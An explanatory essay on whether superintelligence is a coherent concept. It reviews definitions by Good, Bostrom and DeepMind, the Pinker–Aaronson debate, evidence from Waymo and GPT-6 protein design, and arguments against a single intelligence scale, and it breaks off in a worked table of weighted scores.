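# Is superintelligence a coherent concept, or is intelligence bounded by goals?

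## What "superintelligence" means, and what would make the concept coherent

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. The word usually refers to a machine that nobody has built yet, and much of the writing on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence assumes that somebody could. Some critics question the concept itself. They argue that intelligence is always skill at reaching some goal, so the phrase "far more intelligent than us" describes nothing definite until someone names the goal. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a version of this objection against the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Other critics accept that the phrase describes something definite but doubt that people could recognise it.

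The strength of these objections depends on which definition of superintelligence the critic has in mind and what they mean by "incoherent". Both vary more than people in the debate tend to acknowledge.

### The main definitions

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), traces the idea to Irving John Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to surpass the best individual at each activity, beating the best chess player at chess and also the best physicist at physics. Good then observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design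 better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first step of that argument requires only a machine that surpasses people at designing machines, even if it surpasses them at nothing else.

Most later writers use a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has worded it in several ways. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among them. Such an intellect could be made of anything and need not be conscious. A 2009 piece for the website Edge kept the comparison with the best human brains but widened the range to every significant cognitive domain. The book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the comparison with "humans" instead, and defined a superintelligence as an intellect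 whose cognitive performance far exceeds theirs in "virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in a lecture at Gresham College (Wilks (2019)), quoted another of Bostrom's versions, which makes the comparison with the best current human minds and narrows the range to "many very general cognitive domains". Bostrom concedes that this version is vague. Wilks explained that it has to mention many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

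These concepts differ slightly. Outperforming people in general is easier than outperforming the best of them, and "many" domains are fewer than "virtually all". The words "of interest" also make the standard definition depend on somebody's interests, presumably human ones, so it already contains a little of what the critics object to.

Bostrom's book also describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out with page references. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom estimates, in a passage quoted in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), that a mind running a million times faster than ours would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they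 far outperform any existing cognitive system. It does best on problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be faster at anything.

Collective superintelligence is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's earlier view. In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, because they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 Bostrom allowed a system of separate minds to qualify, so he must have dropped or relaxed the requirement that a superintelligence be a single intellect. Today's companies still don't qualify because of their poorer performance on many tasks.

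Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at straight away, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually produce the others. That may be right, but they also differ in how easily they can be measured, which bears on the dispute. The reading-group guide uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit faster than one. It is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the *quality* of someone's thinking by ten. Unlike speed and headcount, quality has no agreed unit, and it is the form people mostly have in mind when they imagine a mind beyond our comprehension.

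*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Google DeepMind, gives a more concrete standard. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median individual human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. The paper draws on universal intelligence, a measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, but does not calculate it for anything. Its working standard is instead a comparison with human organisations: in a year or less, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010.

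A machine could meet Good's definition and still fall well short of this standard. It might be better than any individual at everything, including chemistry, and yet do worse than twenty thousand chemists working for a decade. Genewein and colleagues also mention a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. They say it would arguably be a kind of superintelligence too, between their AGI and their ASI, since no single human is an expert in everything. They also considered a stricter test, on which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this test aside, partly because it might be much harder to meet.

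Official usage is much looser than any of this. An executive order of September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the new term covers everything federal law already counts as AI, which would seem to include an ordinary chess program.

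### Goals, environments and capability

A *goal* is the outcome an agent's behaviour aims at, or the outcome by which someone judges that behaviour. For the chess program, this is checkmate. An agent's *environment* is the situation it acts in, including the rules that determine what its actions lead to. For the program, this is the board, the laws of chess, the clock and the opponent.

*Capability* is how well a system achieves a stated goal in a stated environment. A claim about the program's capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both. "It beats grandmasters in nine games out of ten at ten minutes a side" does this, but "it is very capable" does not. If the environment changes, the capability may disappear. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Changing the goal can have the same effect, even with the same board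 and opponent. A program built to win may be hopeless at losing narrowly to a seven-year-old without the child noticing, a skill many parents have.

A *user* is the person or organisation that sets an AI system's goals and uses its output, such as a teacher who runs the program in chess lessons. An *evaluator* is whoever judges how well the system did by some standard of success. A tournament arbiter is an evaluator who needs only the rules, while a jury awarding a prize for the most beautiful game also needs taste.

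In these terms, Bostrom's 2014 definition is a claim about a very long list of pairs, each made up of a goal and an environment. A superintelligence is much more capable than people on virtually every pair that interests us. So the definition already treats capability as relative to goals. It adds the claim that one system could be ahead on nearly all of these pairs.

### Four things "coherent" can mean

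Someone who calls superintelligence incoherent may mean that the description contradicts itself, that nobody could tell whether something met it, or that the word seems to name one property but covers a loose bundle of them. Sometimes the complaint is only that physics rules superintelligence out, which is a claim about the world rather than a flaw in the concept.

| | Free of contradiction? | Recognisable if met? | One property? | Physically possible? |
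|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square circle | No | There is nothing to meet | No, two that exclude each other | No |
| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | Yes, near enough | Yes | No |
| Horsepower | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A square circle is impossible by definition, because all points on a circle are the same distance from its centre, while a square's corners are farther from its centre than the middles of its sides are. A perpetual motion machine can be described without self-contradiction, for example as a sealed wheel that does useful work for ever. But that description conflicts with the conservation of energy, a law people had to discover by investigating the world. Inspectors could also recognise such a wheel. No finite test would prove that it turns for ever, but they would have enough evidence if it had already delivered far more energy than it could possibly have stored.

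Horsepower passes every test, and it is the most useful of the three comparisons because it began as a comparison with an animal. Horses vary, a strong one can briefly exceed one horsepower, and a steam engine has little in common with a horse. The concept is still coherent because horses and engines both do work at some rate, and engineers fixed the unit at about 746 watts. So a concept can be coherent even when its yardstick is a living creature that varies, though it helps if the creature and the machine share a property that comes in amounts.

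Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is not self-contradictory, and in single domains such as chess, machines already exceed human performance by the margin it requires. A careless definition, however, might require a superintelligence to exceed whatever humans could achieve with any tools they might ever make. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could then build a superintelligence and give it the task, so they would always match it. Their 2010 cut-off looks arbitrary, but it is meant to rule this out, since ten years with the technology of 2010 would not be enough to build the machine first.

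Superintelligence is harder to recognize than to define. The DeepMind standard is fairly definite, but testing it directly would mean assembling tens of thousands of experts, taking away every tool invented since 2010 and waiting ten years, for each task in turn. Nobody is going to do that, so evaluators would have to infer superintelligence from its results. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends roughly that approach. It treats "intelligence" as a label for an observed phenomenon that nobody yet understands well. Such a phenomenon can still have effects, just as a forest fire burns people who know no chemistry. Over thirty years, humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none, and something about human brains accounts for the difference, whatever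 the right definition of intelligence turns out to be.

This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a precise definition before the discussion can begin, because it shows that a large gap in ability can be obvious from its effects. But in the Nobel example the more capable species does the counting, and the example doesn't show whether the less capable species could do it. It also doesn't show whether the "something" is one trait or many.

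The concept looks most vulnerable on the question of whether intelligence is one property or a bundle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and they argue that no non-arbitrary method would reduce this to one number. If they are right, Bostrom's definition can still survive, because a system far ahead of humans in virtually every domain comes out ahead under almost any weighting of the domains. But other common claims need a single scale. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". We could establish that a system is more capable in every field by comparing it with humans one field at a time, but "1000x" requires a unit of measurement. Talk of intelligence growing exponentially also requires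 a unit because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, one has to be able to plot intelligence on the vertical axis of the graph.

No known physical law rules out superintelligence in the way that the conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine. Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the maximum information that a finite region can hold, and the problems that no computer can solve in principle. These limits also apply to human brains, and none is known to fall at the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that such limits do not easily settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. There is clearly room to exceed human speed, since Bostrom estimates, according to the reading-group guide, that electronic components run about ten million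 times faster than neurons. No comparable figure exists for the quality of thinking.

### Whose goals?

"Goal" is also ambiguous, and this ambiguity probably does more harm in the dispute than the one in "coherent". It can mean the system's own goal, the user's goal, or the standard an evaluator applies. Suppose the chess teacher sets the program to play a pupil, and a jury later considers the game for its beauty prize. The program chooses the moves that most improve its chances of winning, the teacher wants the pupil to learn something, and the jury is looking for surprise and daring. If the program mates the pupil in nine moves, it has played perfectly by its own goal, but it has wasted the teacher's lesson and given the jury nothing to consider for the prize.

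An argument that starts from one of these sets of goals can easily reach a conclusion about another. Jurors may never agree on which game was the most beautiful, but who won is still a fact. A teacher who only asks the program for gentle games learns little about how it would do against the world champion, but this doesn't make the program any weaker.

The sets can affect each other, though. If a developer trains a new program by rewarding it for every game the jurors like, the jurors' standard becomes something close to the program's own goal, and the program may well acquire their blind spots. Whether a limit on the people around a machine also limits the machine depends on connections like this, which have to be argued for case by case.

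With these terms defined, the dispute reduces to three questions. In which of the four senses, if any, is superintelligence a coherent concept? Do users' goals and disagreements over values limit how intelligent a machine can be, or only how well anyone can evaluate it? Could a superintelligence do any tasks that humans could not?

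## The argument that there are as many intelligences as there are goals

Pinker made his case in June 2022, during a long email exchange about large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) contains Pinker's essay, a response, and Pinker's answer to that response. The exchange began with the question of whether bigger models of the same kind would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Pinker thought the question was probably ill-conceived, because he considered the concept of "general intelligence" meaningless. In his view, people who used the term either defined it circularly as "smarter than humans in every way", without explaining "smarter", or had in mind a magical power to solve any problem. He offered his own definition, and most of his argument depends on it.

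### The argument step by step

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent. Reasoning cannot supply it, so something outside the system has to build it in.
3. No physical system knows every law of the world it inhabits.
4. Therefore there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
5. Therefore there will be no superintelligence, only "better and better gadgets".

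Pinker illustrates the first step with basketball. A strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to throw the game. A strategy can also be smart under NBA rules and stupid under a college league's rules.

The second step comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reason serves our desires and cannot choose them. Pinker had defended this step two years earlier in a conversation with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). He said that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. The third step excludes a system that could work out the right action in every situation without having to learn anything first.

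These three steps are hard to dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence in similar terms, and the first step is close to the claim that capability is always relative to a goal and an environment. The argument's problems begin at step 4.

### One mechanism can serve many goals

"An intelligence" in step 4 could mean a skill at reaching one particular goal in one particular environment, in which case step 4 is true almost by definition. Or it could mean the mechanism inside a brain or a computer that produces the skill. Step 5 needs this second meaning, because it is a prediction that engineers will build many gadgets, each with its own job. But steps 1 to 3 do not show that every goal needs its own mechanism.

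A satnav illustrates the gap. How good a route is depends entirely on the destination, so the best route to the airport is useless for getting to the hospital. There are as many best routes as there are pairs of starting point and destination, yet one route-finding program computes all of them. The driver supplies the destination from outside, as step 2 requires.

Andrew Gauthier, a reader commenting on Aaronson's post, made this objection with Pinker's own example. NBA and college rules call for different strategies, but the same basketball player can come up with both, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. The point also holds for a player who throws a game. To lose without anyone noticing, the player has to know which shots a good player would make, which takes much the same knowledge as winning.

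Step 2 may even support the opposing view. If what to want and how to get it are independent questions, a designer can change the goal and keep the machinery that works out how to achieve it. Russell observed in the Future of Life Institute conversation that whole disciplines work this way. Control theorists take a cost function as given and design a controller to minimise it, and statisticians take a loss function as given. An engineer can therefore use the same mathematics to steer a rocket or heat a greenhouse. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, starts from the same independence.

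Step 3 gives less support than it seems to. It rules out omniscience, and Pinker's conclusion denies an "omnipotent" superintelligence, but Bostrom's definition requires only that a system perform far better than people, who also have to manage without knowing every law of the world.

Pinker needs one more premise to get from step 4 to step 5, something like "a mechanism that is good at one goal is usually little use for others". He does believe this. In the second round of the debate, he said that the techniques behind recent successes in AI are useless for many other problems, and that nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. That may be true, but it is a claim about how particular mechanisms work, which no definition of intelligence can establish. People are also some evidence against the premise, because some are very good at algebraic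 number theory, which is not among the goals Pinker lists as built into us by natural selection, such as comfort, status and the well-being of loved ones.

### An Einstein running a thousand times faster

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone superintelligence, and instead gave the example of an AI that responds to every situation exactly as Albert Einstein would have, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. At that speed, a year of thought takes under nine hours, and the decade between Einstein's two theories takes about three and a half days. In a year, the AI would think whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak.

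One way to build it would be to simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Nobody has the scan this would need, but Aaronson only wanted to show that such a machine is possible in principle. It is possible if thinking is a form of computation, a theory Pinker accepts. Aaronson then imagined adding thousands of fast copies each of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to talk to one another. Such a population would soon be the main intellectual force on earth, and the original humans would have little to do except understand its output and carry it out. Aaronson thought this deserved the name "superintelligence". If so, whether anyone can build one is an engineering question that philosophy cannot settle.

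One of Pinker's several replies was that AI research was not heading in this direction at all, which is true but does not address whether such a machine is possible. His more interesting reply was that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein never came to terms with quantum mechanics, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell, another genius, wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government. Few people would call a machine superintelligent if it gave such advice in nanoseconds. Pinker concluded that brilliance is a system that does particular things in particular ways, and that speeding it up does not make it able to do other things.

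This argument works against a fast Einstein on his own, because Bostrom's definition covers virtually all domains of interest and Einstein would still be an amateur in most of them. It works less well against Aaronson's whole population, which includes people with very different gifts. A reader, Mateus Araújo, added that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in every field, and that producing both theories of relativity within hours would be enough for him. That standard is lower than Bostrom's but still far above anything a human physicist has done.

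Pinker next replied that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed would hardly matter. Suppose each theory can be written as a string of *n* binary digits. A machine that tries all 2ⁿ strings one by one needs time proportional to 2ⁿ. Since 1,000 is about 2¹⁰, a machine a thousand times faster could search only about ten digits further in the same time, reaching 110 digits instead of 100, for example. Pinker wrote that what matters is looking in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and that this depends on the quality of the intelligence as well as its speed.

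Aaronson answered that Pinker's calculation applies to a machine that searches blindly, while the machine in the example simulates Einstein and so already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. A search that took Einstein ten years using those shortcuts would take the simulation a thousandth of that time, however large the search space is. Aaronson chose Einstein because imagining a machine that was *better* than Einstein at finding shortcuts would have assumed something that might be impossible.

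This answer works well for the theories that Einstein actually found, but it is less secure for the rest of the simulated millennium, because his shortcuts might have stopped working. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who took part in the email exchange, suggested speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. The likely result is thousands of mediocre papers. Davis inferred that speed has little to do with genius and that nobody can be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have produced. Aaronson granted that a thousand years might have yielded little beyond what Einstein achieved in life, but called this a radical position that should not be the default. Neither could check. Still, Davis accepted that the great papers of 1905 might have arrived within a day and general relativity within a week, which concedes much of what the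 example was meant to show.

Pinker's last reply was that science has to wait for experiments. Faster thinking would not speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials, so making scientists a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. Aaronson had already allowed for this by having the simulated Einstein wait what would feel like an excruciatingly long time while human physicists ran the tests. Araújo thought the delay would matter less than Pinker supposed, because he reckoned that the theoretical groundwork for special relativity was in place by 1862, forty-three years before Einstein published it. How much experiment and search limit performance is a real question, but a limit on the rate of discovery does not make the idea of a faster machine incoherent.

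The example therefore shows that two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are easy to describe without contradiction. A fast Einstein is a speed superintelligence, at least in physics, and the population of fast geniuses is a collective one. The example doesn't cover quality superintelligence, which would have better ideas than Einstein would at any speed. Pinker's remark about shortcuts shows that he wanted someone to define this third kind.

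### The g factor and Superman

In July 2022, Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* passed on a question from the writer Sarah Constantin that seemed to expose an inconsistency in Pinker's position. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists summarise this correlation in a single statistical quantity, *g* or the "general factor", which accounts for a large share of the differences between people's scores. Pinker has long defended *g* as a valid measure. Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real, it should stop making sense far beyond the highest human score.

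Pinker replied that *g* is real but irrelevant. It measures differences among humans, who occupy a narrow range, and it exists only because their scores on different tests rise and fall together. He compared it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with more powerful engines often have better sound systems too, but this doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending the rating upwards. He also noted that if superintelligence meant extremely high scores on IQ tests, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person, though they could not drive a car.

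Pinker seems to be right about *g* itself. The correlation between abilities that defines it doesn't hold outside our species. People with a superb memory for digits tend to have other strong abilities, but the programs of the 1970s had that memory and almost no other abilities. The IQ scale has a related problem. Its average is set at 100 and its standard deviation at 15 points, so an IQ of 1,000 would be sixty standard deviations above the average. If scores are normally distributed, the highest among eight billion people should be only six to seven standard deviations above it, so a score of 1,000 has no meaning on this scale.

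In his first essay, Pinker also compared *g* to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that does not explain how cars move. This comparison helps his argument less, because the horsepower scale has a fixed unit and so extends far beyond any horse. But *g* has no such unit, and weighting many tasks to produce one score raises other problems.

Superintelligence may not require *g*. A commenter on *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that *g* exists in humans largely because our brains have roughly the same architecture, and agrees that AI systems have no such factor apart from their raw amount of computation. But the commenter thinks that treating intelligence as a bundle of capacities only slightly weakens the arguments for an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's domain-by-domain definition of superintelligence does not depend on a general factor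 either.

Pinker's final analogy compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, superhuman strength and so on, and would recognise a being that had them all. But no single advanced physiology produces the whole set, and an athlete cannot acquire it by taking more and more steroids. Engineers build machines that fly and machines that see through flesh, each with its own technology. The concept of "superpower" would be useless for understanding any of them, and Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is useless in the same way.

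Aaronson replied that someone from a few centuries ago might well think we have superpowers, since we can summon any of several billion people onto a screen in our hands. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about the digital computer and doubts that a single device could be used for doing difficult sums, playing music, reading books and ordering food, because such different abilities seem to have nothing in common. The sceptic's reasoning is the same as Pinker's, and it would have been wrong, because all these tasks turned out to be computations that one kind of machine can run.

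So neither the list of abilities nor a dictionary definition of "intelligence" can show whether Pinker or Aaronson is right. Flight and X-ray vision have little in common physically. Arithmetic and music playback seem just as different, but they have a great deal in common once they are written as programs. Pinker's argument requires intellectual tasks to be like flight and X-ray vision, while Aaronson's requires them to be like arithmetic and music playback.

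### What Pinker conceded

Pinker changed the debate when he wrote, almost in passing, that one could define superintelligence just as one can define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle. He added, "And you could even recognize it if you ever saw it." He thought it was incoherent only in the sense that it could not physically exist.

Aaronson uses "coherent" to mean roughly "we could recognise it if we saw it". By that standard, a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, while a square circle is incoherent, and anyone told to make one would have to ask what was really wanted. Pinker had just granted that superintelligence is coherent in this sense. Aaronson had taken him to be denying that anyone could recognise a superintelligence, so if they disagreed only about what physics allows, their disagreement was not the one Aaronson had supposed.

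Pinker named no physical law that a superintelligence would break. Aaronson pointed to the accidents that shaped the human brain. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted its size, and evolution never selected it for understanding advanced mathematics. It would be odd if a brain with that history were anywhere near the physical limit of intelligence. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that much better minds are impossible, though it does not prove that they are possible.

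Pinker then clarified that he had meant superintelligence "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world", and he did not accept that "coherent" means "recognisable". This version of his objection, that the word covers a bundle of different things, fits the Superman analogy best. Aaronson responded that nuclear bombs and computers also corresponded to nothing in the world when people first imagined them.

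Pinker's last argument suggested that a machine that surpassed humans at everything might never be built because it would be too difficult and of too little use. He compared it to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners that people expected in the 1960s. Physics permits them, but they would be formidably difficult to make and hardly worth having, and nobody has built one. Similarly, each human task is hard enough for a machine on its own, and nobody has much reason to duplicate an entire human. Here Pinker was making a forecast about engineering and economics, which can be compared with what engineers have done since.

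### Driving and proteins, four years on

Pinker used driving as an example of how hard a single task can be. The goal is simple and the incentives are enormous, yet in 2022 a machine that surpassed human drivers appeared to be "years if not decades away". Aaronson thought the best prototypes were already nearly as safe as human drivers, at least within a well-mapped city.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, it reports a reduction of 95%. In an independent analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that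 Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Austin was an exception, with a total crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. Jacobs also notes, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*, that the "average" driver includes people who are drunk or exhausted, and that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's data happened on streets with limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of the human ones. So these figures establish that Waymo's cars can drive capably on city streets in the areas it serves, but not that they would outdo an alert driver on any road. For those city streets, the correct estimate was "years" rather than "decades".

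Pinker's broader point about driving has held up better than his timing. He credited progress to enormous ingenuity directed at this one problem, not to developing "an AI with a high IQ". Waymo's service is a very good special-purpose system, and it grew out of a project that started in 2009 with the single aim of making cars drive themselves.

Proteins are a harder case for Pinker. He listed a protein-folding predictor among the gadgets he thought engineers should build instead of imitating human intelligence. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids, and their order largely determines the shape it folds into. Designing a new protein means choosing a shape that will perform the desired function, then finding a sequence that folds into it. Biologists have relied on different specialised AI models for different stages of this work.

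In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could do much of this work by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes researchers switching between tasks by changing the prompt, without retraining the model. The tasks included predicting where a small molecule will attach to a protein and working out how it fits when the researchers already know one of the bonds. In Pinker's terms, the user supplied a new goal from outside and the mechanism stayed the same.

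Specialised models did help GPT-6.2 in the main laboratory experiment. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and wrote code to generate shapes for small proteins that would attach to them. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then proposed the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models helped to choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reported that 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, but such rates depend on how strictly a team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding. In other experiments, GPT-6.2 supplied the sequences itself. When it redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions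 showed binding.

Computer tests compare general and specialised models more directly. The figures below come from Infobae and from *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需"外援"即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required fragment | 43.7% succeeded | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% succeeded | 17.1% (Proteina) |
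| Predicting how a small molecule fits into a protein | about 93% accurate | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence (score from 0 to 1) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

On the task Pinker named, in the bottom row, the gadget wins easily. Joy Jiao, who leads life-sciences research at OpenAI, stressed that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Some scientists also suspect that language models are partly reproducing their training data. OpenAI has modest but relevant evidence against this. For one entirely new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialised models to keep an advantage on most individual tasks, as Kasanmascheff reported in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design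 Proteins That Bound to Targets*.

Pačesa may well be right, but Pinker's argument would still have a problem. It depends on mechanisms that are good at one goal being of little use for others, yet a general-purpose model matched or beat specialised ones on three of the four tasks in the table. A lasting edge for specialised models would not rule out superintelligence either. Aaronson considered that outcome in a 2022 comment under the first debate, where he imagined that every AI keeps to a narrow goal, but that for any such goal there is an AI that outperforms the best people. Bostrom's 2014 definition allows a superintelligence to consist of many parts. If someone connected those narrow systems so that each problem went to the one that could solve it, the combined system would meet that definition even though it consisted entirely of gadgets.

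## Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale

Anyone can rank two people by height and state the difference in centimetres. Some critics hold that intelligence has no such single scale, and conclude that "smarter than humans" is an empty phrase. A superintelligence made entirely of gadgets might not have any overall level of intelligence.

### The case against a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. He wrote that people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses further up and a superintelligence far beyond them. But zoologists have no measurement that would rank a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale from least to most intelligent, as they should if there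 were such a scale. They have many measurements of many kinds of cognition, and people don't come first on all of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns.

Kelly also compares the ladder of intelligence to the ladder of evolution, which has no basis in biology because every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors. This comparison is weaker, because bacteria and people can evolve for the same three billion years without being equally good at a particular task, such as algebra.

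Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against a single scale by imagining how someone would build one. The builder sorts all cognitive tasks into types, gives each type a weight, tests a system on all of them and combines the results into one score, perhaps with a penalty for hopeless failure at something important. Suppose the system scores 3.56 on this "Model X". There will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number. The score depends on choices such as whether to include vision. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes highly complex processing, but it is not at all clear that this ability belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human cognition and much of what AI researchers have worked on.

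Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute only the combining of many scores into one, not individual scores such as whether a system finds the objects in the room. The method of combining them would matter little if all the scores rose and fell together, because nearly any weighting would then produce nearly the same ranking. Human test scores do this to some extent, which is the basis for *g*. For AI systems the evidence is mixed. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared a single index of AI models' benchmark results with a set of several factors, and its structural and predictive tests gave conflicting results.

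### Hard problems and coffee mugs

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and worse at others, with surprising errors even in its best subjects. Current systems fit this description fairly well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, notes that AI has contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The paper then tests eighteen models on questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

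The exam has 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants of the same task. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they succeeded at least once in every family. But when Kelly and colleagues counted only consistent success, across repeated tries and all the variants, the five averaged 85.8%, with the best at 92.4% and the worst at 80.5%. Across all eighteen models, the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding always ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

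Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots, and kept a seed question only if at least one of five calibration models got it wrong in four attempts. These figures therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The exam does show that the weak spots exist and that they persist in models that can do much harder things.

Models' performance is also uneven across different wordings of the same question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put each question to models in several equivalent formulations, typically seven to ten, and sorted the questions by whether a model answered correctly in all, some or none of them. Two models could have the same accuracy with quite different proportions of the three. So even a score on one benchmark summarizes many smaller results, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's question about weights could apply to those results too.

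These failures do not make the models unintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without casting doubt on human intelligence. They also do not count a machine's high IQ test score as evidence of broad abilities.

### One system can be ahead under every weighting

A small example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Suppose an evaluator scores systems from 0 to 1 in only two environments, a chemistry laboratory and a negotiation. System A scores 0.9 in the laboratory and 0.2 in the negotiation, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If chemistry has a weight of 1/2 and negotiation a weight of 1/8, A's total is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475. The table also gives the totals with the weights swapped and adds a third system, C.

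| | Chemistry | Negotiation | Total, weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Total, weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
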